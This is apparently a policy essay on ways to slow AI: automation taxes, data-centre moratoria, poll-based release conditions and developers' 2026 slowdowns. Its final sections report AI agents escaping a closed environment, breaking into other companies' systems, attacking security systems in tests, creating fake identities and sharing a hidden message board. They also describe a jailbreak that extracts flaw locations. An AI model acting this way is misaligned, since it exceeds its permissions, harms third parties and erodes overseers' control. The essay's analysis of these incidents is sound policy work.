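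Suppose the affected workers' wages add up to twice the spending on the technology, an extra dollar is worth 20% more to them than to the average household, and ε is 0.2. If we count only these workers, the tax would be 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8%. As workers leave the declining occupation, W shrinks, and the tax eventually falls to zero.

Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of workers in disrupted routine jobs left them each year, so about three-quarters would still be there after ten years. The best tax on the technologies that replaced these workers would have been 7.5–10% between 1985 and 1995, then declined, reaching 1% by 2020 on the fastest schedule. The affected workers' welfare fell by 1–3% without the tax and would have risen by up to 1% with it. The main assumption is again that the government cannot identify these workers and compensate them directly.

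Lehr and Restrepo also estimated that, for routine jobs, society would not gain from slower improvement in the technology itself, even with no tax in place. A small tax on use discourages only the automation that was barely profitable, so society loses little output, and the government can share out the revenue. Slower progress makes the technology more expensive for every user and raises no revenue. A government with the best tax in place always gains from faster progress, since it can still slow adoption by taxing use.

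This is a strong reason to respond to job loss by limiting AI's rollout instead of its development. The model leaves out dangerous capabilities, so this reason has no bearing on whether a government should slow development because of them.

### Steering, and the limits of a brake

Anthropic cites Korinek and Stiglitz's *Steering Technological Progress* (2026) for the idea that governments should steer or sequence a technology's rollout. The paper focuses mainly on which kinds of technology to encourage. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with assistants that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. He suggests lower taxes on labour and perhaps targeted taxes on technologies that purely replace workers.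 The targeted taxes would slow AI that replaces workers without slowing AI that assists them.

Korinek and Stiglitz's central assumption is that redistribution is imperfect. They find that steering is more valuable when the safety net is less efficient. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefit of steering rises up to a critical point and then declines. Beyond that point, the best policy shifts towards redistribution, because protecting jobs achieves less when the work is worth little.

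Anthropic's tiers follow much the same path. The company proposes rules on displacement once unemployment reaches 10%, and turns to income support and new taxes if unemployment exceeds historical peaks. It expects some of the earlier measures to be withdrawn at that stage, because they could entrench the link between jobs and income. This partly answers the problem of a slowdown that never ends. If demand for labour fell permanently, the government would eventually stop trying to preserve jobs and instead support people in other ways. Anthropic doesn't say when the government should make that switch.

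The timing of the brake fits the economics less well. In both calibrated models, the tax begins as soon as the new technology arrives and fades as workers move into other occupations. Anthropic would wait until unemployment had roughly doubled before using its strongest measures. But Lehr and Restrepo's model has no unemployment. Workers stay in declining jobs on falling pay until they can move, so a trigger based on unemployment would never fire, even though the tax is worth having from the first year. Triggers based on the earnings of workers in exposed occupations, and on the rate at which they move to other jobs, would fit the theory better. They would also provide the release condition that Anthropic leaves out, because the brake could ease as the affected workers recovered.

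A tax of 5–10% may not suit AI, because both calibrations describe the automation of routine jobs over several decades, and AI could spread much faster. Beraja and Zorzi report larger gains from slowing automation when the wage gap opens faster than in their data. However, both models assume that displaced workers can move to other occupations. If AI took over most of those too, delay would still postpone the loss of income, but workers could not use the extra time to move to safer jobs.

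### Lost customers

A different argument for slowing AI is that displacing workers can reduce firms' own profits, because those workers are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which each firm keeps all the savings from replacing its workers but bears only part of the resulting fall in sales. With ten equal firms, competitors bear nine-tenths of the lost sales. Every firm therefore automates more than would be best for the firms as a group. Firms do this even when they foresee the result, because a firm that holds back still loses sales when its rivals automate.

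In the middle range, where firms automate some tasks but not all, the excess share of tasks they automate is

λ(1 − η)w × (1 − 1/N) / k.

Here w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, η is the share of lost income that displaced workers recover, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example with many firms, in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. Firms then automate at twice the rate that would maximise their combined profits.

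The tax that corrects this equals the sales other firms lose when a firm automates a task. In the example, the tax is 35% of the wage, which is more than the AI costs. These values are illustrative, and the basic model assumes that firms' owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax that assumption and still find too much automation. Even so, their result is stronger evidence that the problem could exist than it is for a tax of this size.

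### Compensation without delay

The main alternative is for governments to let firms automate at full speed and to help the people who lose. Lehr and Restrepo's own model supports this in principle. If a government could direct money to exactly the workers a technology had harmed, it would have no reason to tax the technology, because everyone would get the benefits sooner and nobody would be worse off.

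In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil (2026) sorts opinion on AI and work into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade, and their remedies include selectively slowing adoption. The "patient" expect change to take several decades, partly because organisations are slow to rearrange their work, and they regard limits on AI as premature and probably counterproductive. The "excited" expect AI to create more work than it destroys, so they see the task as helping people move into the new jobs. Tawil looks for policies that make sense whichever camp is right, and recommends better data and trials of wage insurance and practical training, but does not propose slowing adoption.

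Evidence on how well compensation works is uneven. Anthropic cites US evidence that wage insurance can pay for itself by reducing spending on unemployment benefits and raising tax receipts, but notes less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record, but shorter courses connected to particular employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly.

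Identifying the workers AI has displaced is harder still. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a long-standing US programme, supports workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, but officials must certify that trade was the cause. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for each dollar of income workers lost to trade, payments from the programme rose by less than one cent. Certifying AI as the cause could be even more difficult. If an office stops hiring juniors after its senior staff start using AI, no official could identify who was displaced.

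Cost is another obstacle to compensating workers. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching their tax's benefit to workers in automated occupations would require the government to give each worker about $19,000 on average, or $1.1 trillion in total. That is about forty times the long-run cost of Trade Adjustment Assistance at its 2022 budget. The comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage of compensation, because most of the $1.1 trillion is a transfer between people, while the tax has costs that don't appear in a budget, such as lower wages for workers whose jobs are safe.

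The form of compensation also matters. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a universal basic income protects living standards but doesn't change how much firms automate, because people receive the same payment whether or not they lose their jobs. Wage insurance and retraining do reduce excess automation, because they replace income that would otherwise disappear. The excess would halve if displaced workers recovered 65% of their lost income instead of 30%, and vanish if they recovered all of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax fully corrects the problem, but this depends on their judgement, based on past episodes of job loss, that workers are unlikely to recover all their lost income.

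The objection to compensation is that, although it works for the people it reaches, it has seldom reached enough of them. But a tax is also hard to target. In the models, the tax falls on technology that replaces workers, whereas a real tax would probably fall on AI in general, including tools that make workers more productive. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that even deciding which activities count as AI is difficult. A government that cannot identify which workers lost their jobs to AI may also struggle to identify which AI systems replaced them.

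### Other proposals tied to jobs data

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) listed taxes on automation among the ideas governments might consider if AI caused measurable job losses. The company stressed that these were not necessarily its own positions. The June framework mentions levies on AI use only in Tier 3, as a possible source of revenue. Anthropic has not endorsed a tax as the way to slow AI in Tier 2.

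On 7 August 2026, three House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. The bill would tax major AI companies, automatically raise the rate if unemployment climbed, and use the money to create jobs in areas such as construction and care, Fortune (2026) reported. A new Work Protection Administration would run the job programme, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

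Casar, one of the three, also wants the tax to change employers' behaviour. In an op-ed for The American Prospect, he points out that an employer who replaces a worker with AI stops paying payroll tax on that job. AI providers would pay his tax, at a higher rate for AI that large corporations use. How much the tax slowed adoption would depend on how much of it providers passed on to customers.

*AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported in March that Senator Brian Schatz had drafted two measures. One would tax the revenue of AI companies. The other would trigger "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters in a row. This threshold is much closer to today's rate than Anthropic's 10%, but the report does not list slowing AI among the responses.

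| Proposal | Indicator | Action | Effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Tier 2 | Unemployment of about 10% | Regulations and incentives for firms | Slows it, by rules yet to be written |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Rising unemployment | A higher tax on major AI companies | Slows it if AI becomes more expensive |
| Schatz's second draft | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | An automatic government response | Unspecified |

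Most other proposals would not slow AI. Six bills that GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviewed focus on collecting data and training workers. Faivre and Cen's survey of tax plans includes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. The bill would spread the gains from AI, but a one-time tax wouldn't make automating the next job more expensive, as a tax on each use of AI would.

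Taxes have practical advantages over direct limits on deployment. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, whereas other bills often need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster. Tax authorities also already know how to collect and audit taxes.

None of these proposals would stop or delay the training of a new model because of unemployment, wages or layoffs. The best argument for a rule that did so would be that it is easier to enforce, because a regulator can supervise a handful of frontier developers more easily than millions of employers. But the rule would do little for jobs in the short run, because existing models would stay in use, and it would delay models that might help workers or cure diseases.

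## Which proposals wait for institutions or the public to be ready?

Anthropic's unemployment rule would leave firms free to automate until the damage showed in the jobs figures. Other proposals would slow AI now and let it speed up only when something missing today is in place, such as new laws, the public's agreement or better defences against what the models can do. Most of them therefore depend on a condition for ending the slowdown. Under Anthropic's rule, a slowdown may never start if nobody can tell whether AI has pushed unemployment to 10%, whereas a slowdown that depends on public agreement may continue indefinitely if nobody can tell whether the public has agreed.

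### Laws that do not exist yet

The most detailed example is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate on 25 March. From the day it became law, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre, and work already under way would have to stop. The halt would last until Congress had enacted one or more laws ensuring that:

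- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity";
- workers benefit from the economic gains of AI and robotics, including through policies that prevent job displacement and that share the companies' wealth with the American people;
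- data centres built or upgraded after the moratorium do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive government subsidies, and they create union jobs with strong labour standards;
- the communities that such a data centre would affect have the power to approve or reject it.

One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. This makes the release condition easy to observe, because anyone can check whether a statute contains a sentence ending the moratorium, even if lawyers could argue for years over whether the law really "ensures" that AI displaces nobody.

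The clause also leaves the decision entirely to Congress. A later Congress could attach that sentence to a weak law or repeal the moratorium, because no Congress can bind its successors. The bill's main effect would be that companies could no longer keep building if Congress does nothing, which would give them a strong reason either to help pass protective laws or to lobby for repeal.

The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to report every quarter on each AI data centre's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. These figures could help Congress judge whether some of the conditions on data centres have been met. The bill does not require similar reports on unsafe products or displaced workers.

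Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called the bill a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill would stop the construction of AI data centres. Companies could still train and sell models using the data centres they already have, so the bill would have little effect at first but would restrict both development and rollout as companies ran short of computing power. To discourage companies from moving the work abroad, the bill would ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the ban would initially cover most of the world.

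Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Neither version is likely to advance, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

New York has actually imposed a moratorium, with a much narrower condition for lifting it. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order suspending certain state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The suspension lasts until the state's Department of Public Service submits a final environmental impact statement with its findings, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The department must study energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the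 effects on disadvantaged communities. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline.

Anyone can see whether the department has submitted its statement, but the pause would end even if the study found serious harm and the state had done nothing about it. Kelles's *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response* welcomes the wait for a full review because it would give officials and the public a better basis for the decisions that the order leaves for later.

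New York's legislature had passed its own bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). That bill would stop state permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more for one year (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). It would also add lasting duties on renewable energy, labour standards and support for host communities. On 2 December the bill had not yet reached the governor's desk (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

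| Measure | What stops | What ends the halt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Building and upgrading AI data centres in the US | Laws with the listed protections, one of which ends the moratorium | Congress |
| New York's executive order | Certain state permits at 50 megawatts or more | A final environmental impact statement and findings | The state's Department of Public Service |
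| New York legislature's bill | Certain state permits at 20 megawatts or more | One year passes | Nobody, since the date is fixed |

A halt with a fixed end date will end even if no one has used the time well, while one that lasts until Congress passes a law may never end.

Legislators in fourteen states have introduced restrictions on new data centres, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium before New York did, but the governor vetoed it. A single state can do little to slow AI, because a company that cannot get a permit there can build elsewhere. New York's review also concerns how data centres affect their surroundings, and would be much the same for data centres that don't run AI.

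Some campaigners want a broader condition. Marchers in London, pictured in Gardels (2026), *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, called for a pause on development until legislation provides safety measures and democratic controls. Without a list of the laws required, a government could claim to have met this demand when the marchers disagreed.

### What would count as public buy-in?

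The findings in Sanders's bill quote the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the October 2025 open letter from section 1. The Statement would keep a prohibition on superintelligence in place until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. The letter now has 71,390 signatures. It does not define consensus or buy-in, or specify who would decide when they exist.

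A survey of researchers could measure scientific consensus. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. A release condition could require the share of respondents who see that much risk to fall below, say, 5%. Scher and colleagues present their treaty, whose strict compute limits are described in section 2, as a form that the Statement's prohibition could take. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern it, and they expect that the halt could last decades. Their stated aim is to wait for adequate protection against the risks, which matches the condition about safety more closely than the one about public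 buy-in.

Opinion polls are the cheapest way to measure public support. In late September 2026, an AP-NORC poll asked 2,140 US adults about the pace of AI development in the country. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, a quarter thought it was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% held that view in February. When Fox News asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, 6 in 10 said it was moving too fast.

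These results are strikingly similar, but none of the questions asks what anyone should do. A person can think that AI is moving too fast and still oppose a ban. Results vary more when a question presents a choice or mentions a cost:

- **A choice between two policies.** Fox News found 8 in 10 voters for careful development to manage risks and 2 in 10 for rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Someone who wanted both caution and a lead over China had no suitable answer.
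- **A condition about safety.** In the Future of Life Institute's own 2025 poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development, according to a comment on plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes this as 64% agreement with the Statement, although waiting for proof of safety is only part of what the Statement demands.
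- **A price.** In a Politico poll, 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

AP-NORC's 64% and the Future of Life Institute's 64% therefore measure different things, and neither is a vote for the Statement.

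Poll answers can also cross a threshold within weeks. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) cites a 9–11 May poll in which 71% of Americans said that AI was advancing too fast. About three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents gave that answer to a similar question, which implies a total below 71%. A rule that slowed AI whenever the figure passed 70% would have taken effect in early May and might have lapsed by June.

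Pew let respondents say they were not sure, and 16% did. If a slowdown begins only when most people want one, these undecided people in effect count in favour of continuing, whereas under the Statement they count against it, because the prohibition stays until buy-in is strong. Only 21% thought the pace was about right or too slow, so AI developers would have to persuade everyone who is unsure and many people who now disagree with them.

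A government could make polls more dependable by fixing the question, the sample and the required majority in advance. For example, it might lift the prohibition only after four consecutive quarterly polls in which 60% of adults agreed that companies should be allowed to build superintelligence under a named safety law. This would prevent a single odd result from ending the prohibition, though respondents might still not have thought much about the question.

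Elections carry more authority than polls, but they seldom isolate one issue. In May, New York Governor Kathy Hochul told reporters that a "flat-out moratorium" on data centres was not under discussion. Two months later she imposed one, and then made it central to her autumn re-election campaign (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). This is good evidence that Hochul thought the pause was popular. The vote is harder to interpret, because she also campaigned on the cost of living, and her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, attacked her for failing to prepare for the industry.

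A referendum would isolate the issue, although the United States has no procedure for a national one. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence for weeks or months before they vote, would measure informed opinion, but its members may come to think differently from people who did not hear the evidence. Ireland dealt with this by using both methods on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended a more liberal law in 2017, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional restriction. Such a process is too slow to start an emergency slowdown, but it could suit the decision to end a prohibition, where waiting mainly delays the benefits.

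### Hall's forecast of a backlash

Polls may exaggerate how much people care about AI. Andrew Hall launched the research group Free Systems to study AI and politics, according to *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026). He argues that Americans are anxious about AI but have not yet turned against it. A true backlash, in his sense, involves demands for specific, punitive policies. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 Free Systems essay, Hall cites a poll in which at most 1% of people named AI as the country's most important issue.

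Hall predicts that this will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points, from last summer's 4.3% to about 6.3%, and people have a clear story that AI is to blame. Hall calls the two-point figure "obviously arbitrary" but supports it with past elections, which suggest that each extra point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A loss of two points would have been enough to defeat Donald Trump in 2024.

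The two-point rise is a forecast of when voters will revolt, not a threshold for slowing AI. Hall separately proposes "self-activating triggers", which would commit AI companies to share profits and compensate people for lost jobs if unemployment reached a set level, but would not slow AI. Hall counts data-centre moratoria and blunt bans on deployment among the bad policies that a panicked government might adopt if nobody had prepared better ones.

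The forecast is shaky. Hall admits that the voting estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose and growth was weak, whereas AI might destroy jobs during a boom. New York also adopted its moratorium without a two-point rise in unemployment. Hall would probably reply that the moratorium was not a backlash against AI. The essay cites the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who thinks much of the opposition to data centres is the usual reluctance to live near a large project. Consistent with that view, 29% of respondents in the Politico poll were most concerned about electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job loss.

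Hall's triggers need reliable figures on how many jobs AI has displaced. Saunders, in *The Backlash That Hasn’t Arrived...Yet*, agrees with the plan but asks who would receive the figures. AI companies produce most of the data on how people use AI, and the results of the government's model tests go mainly to commerce, defence and intelligence officials. Saunders finds that no body receiving this information could bargain for displaced workers. A trigger of this kind would probably need such a body, with a legal right to the data.

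### Time for society to harden

The remaining kind of condition concerns defence. Altman remarked that pacing AI could give society time to "harden". This implies a release condition, since development could speed up again once society had hardened, but the remark gives no way to tell when that has happened.

Cybersecurity is a good place to look for a trigger based on society's ability to adapt, because people can count software flaws and repairs. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. If AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, a backlog builds up. For example, if AI companies had reported 5,000 flaws to maintainers, the people who look after the software, and maintainers had fixed 200, then 4,800 would remain unfixed.

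A regulator could turn this into a rule that no company may release a model that is better at finding flaws until maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws already reported. In the example, they would have to fix another 3,800. The rule would be easy to state and check, but the backlog is a poor measure of danger. The flaws existed before the AI found them, and reporting one is the first step towards fixing it. A company could avoid adding to the backlog by no longer looking for flaws, but that would not make the software safer.

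The backlog also depends on two rates:

backlog next month = backlog now + flaws reported − flaws fixed.

If AI found 500 software flaws a month and maintainers fixed 200, the backlog would grow by 300 a month. Halting the training of new models would not reverse this, because existing models would keep finding flaws. Even if all new reports stopped, clearing a backlog of 4,800 flaws at 200 a month would take two years. Better AI might shorten that time by writing and testing repairs, and a development slowdown would then delay the repairs it was meant to allow time for. A rollout slowdown fits the problem better, because the developer could give maintainers a new model first and hold back general release while they worked.

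A simple total also gives every flaw equal weight, although one in a popular web browser can matter more than a hundred in programs that hardly anyone uses. And a hospital may still be vulnerable to a flaw marked as fixed if it has not installed the update.

A more useful indicator would compare how long it takes, after a serious flaw in widely used software is first reported, for most users to install the repair with how long an attacker using the newest generally available AI needs to find and exploit the same flaw. If repairs usually take 60 days and attackers need 20, society has not hardened. The release condition could require repairs to be faster than attacks for, say, nine in ten serious flaws over six months. A public cybersecurity agency could run this comparison better than an AI company, since it could combine reports from many developers and check whether users had installed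 the updates.

Until somebody collects those figures, the backlog can serve as a weaker trigger. A sharp rise could require a regulator to review whether maintainers should get the next model first, while leaving the decision open.

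## What has made AI developers slow down so far?

One of the few ways developers have tried to slow AI is by giving defenders a powerful new model before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI have since delayed or restricted several other models, and the US government has intervened twice.

The table groups these episodes, and one from 2025, by what triggered them. "Company judgement" means a developer held back without a written threshold, an incident or a government demand. No absorption indicator triggered any of the episodes.

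| Start | What slowed | Reason | Kind of trigger | How long, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Release of an OpenAI open-weight model | More safety tests | Company judgement | About three weeks, until OpenAI had done further tests |
| April 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Its hacking ability | Company judgement | Nine weeks, until Anthropic released a similar model with safeguards |
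| 12 June 2026 | All access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security | Government order | 19 days, until the government lifted the order after negotiations |
| June 2026 | Release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | National security | Government request | The first stage of the release |
| 20 July 2026 | Much of OpenAI's training | The break-in at Hugging Face | Incident | Two weeks for the latest models and until 28 August for the largest run, while OpenAI tightened security |
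| 7 August 2026 | Development and release of OpenAI's Astra | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Capability threshold | 27 days, until OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
| By November 2026 | Release of stronger models at both companies | Doubts about controlling them | Company judgement | Continuing |
| November 2026 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next models | Progress on safety and security | Company judgement | Until January at the earliest |

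The 2025 case involved a model whose parameters anyone could download. Altman announced on 11 July that OpenAI would not release it the following week as planned, because the company could not take it back once it was out. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. The developers of the other delayed models had not given planned release dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long those delays were.

### Two models that were good at hacking

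Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before letting its own staff use an early version widely, the first time it had done this for any model. Wide use began on 24 February. In April, Anthropic gave the model to selected partners to help them secure their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The company later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

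No written trigger required Anthropic to withhold the model from general release. In the model's system card, a published account of its abilities and risks, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It held the model back because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

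On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that block help with hacking and some biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier. Anthropic still restricts the versions that lack some of those safeguards. In November, for example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2.

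With Astra, OpenAI did act on a written threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing its own model over hacking ability. Further tests supported the decision. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found two flaws that were previously unknown.

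OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a smaller group (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models a very hard task and an opportunity to attack nearby security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not name a refusal rate that Astra had to reach before release, so it relied on its own judgement that the safeguards were ready.

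### Incidents as triggers

The July slowdown began with an accident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research systems. On 20 July, after discovering this, OpenAI shut down a service that training relied on. Axios reported that the agents had also broken into two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. If the hold on the largest run also began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

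Neither family of proposals relies on incidents to start a slowdown. Unlike a test of abilities, an incident gives evidence about what models did under the safeguards their developer had in place. In July, the break-in led OpenAI to slow training 18 days before its "Critical" threshold did, because OpenAI had not yet designated any model "Critical". OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the main weakness was in how it protected its internal tests, and testing the models' abilities alone would not have revealed that weakness.

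The drawback of a rule based on incidents is that something has to go wrong first. The rule is useful only if the early incidents are small enough to recover from and somebody notices them. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months, and that the company found it only after the break-in.

Developers also respond to similar incidents in different ways. About a week after OpenAI, Anthropic reported that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Fortune (2026), but Anthropic did not announce a pause in training. In August it said that a pause would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The difference may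 have been justified, because Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access, whereas OpenAI's had escaped from a closed environment. But neither company had published a rule specifying which incidents should stop which work.

A fairly simple version of such a rule could require a developer whose AI agent enters another organisation's systems without permission to stop all training that uses the same tools. Training would resume once an outside investigator had confirmed how the agent got in and that the developer had closed that route. The rule would need a minimum level of severity, because if every unsanctioned action stopped training, developers might seldom be able to restart it. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra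 model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

### Where the computing power went

OpenAI's two slowdowns affected its overall research very differently. The July shutdown sharply reduced the computing power used for reinforcement learning, because teams had to rebuild their work in a more secure environment. The August restrictions applied specifically to Astra. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

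These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and the total number of chips in use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their training and experiments to other models, which matches what its staff reported.

Whether this was a problem depends on the purpose of the slowdown. If OpenAI wanted to keep a dangerous model out of poorly secured systems, moving the chips to less capable models was a reasonable result. But a similar restriction would give workers and lawmakers little extra time, because most of the research would continue. Waiting periods produce short delays in Gould and Bostock's model for much the same reason.

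Some costs continue after the pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This makes research slightly more expensive for as long as the monitoring continues, and nobody has to decide when a slowdown should end.

### Orders from Washington

The government's action in June was the most abrupt. On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It suspended them late the same day (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions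 on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026), so it may have slowed some research.

The administration was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Somebody who asked Fable 5 to fix insecure code could learn from its answer where the flaw was, and then exploit it. Older models that were still on sale could reportedly find the same flaws. If so, a threshold based on the ability to find them would have applied to those models too.

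The order also had no clear condition for being lifted. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, citing "significant progress" in negotiations and the company's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Other developers can't tell from this what they would have to do to avoid such an order or to end one.

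OpenAI's experience was milder. In June the administration asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*). OpenAI first offered the model only to vetted partners. Axios reported that by August officials had briefed some companies on a framework for reviewing models before release, but had not defined how much national risk was enough to matter.

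### Models that stay inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

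The companies confirmed only part of this. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to its delay in pretraining. Neither announced a threshold that had delayed a particular model or a condition for releasing that model.

Developers can also leave a model unreleased for ordinary reasons. In August, Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Counting every unreleased model as one held back for being too dangerous would therefore exaggerate how much companies are slowing down.

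Keeping a model internal is a rollout slowdown, so it would not prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models can also speed up the development of their successors. In mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI did 3.1 standard workdays of research for every workday of human labour, though this figure includes work by agents based on released models.

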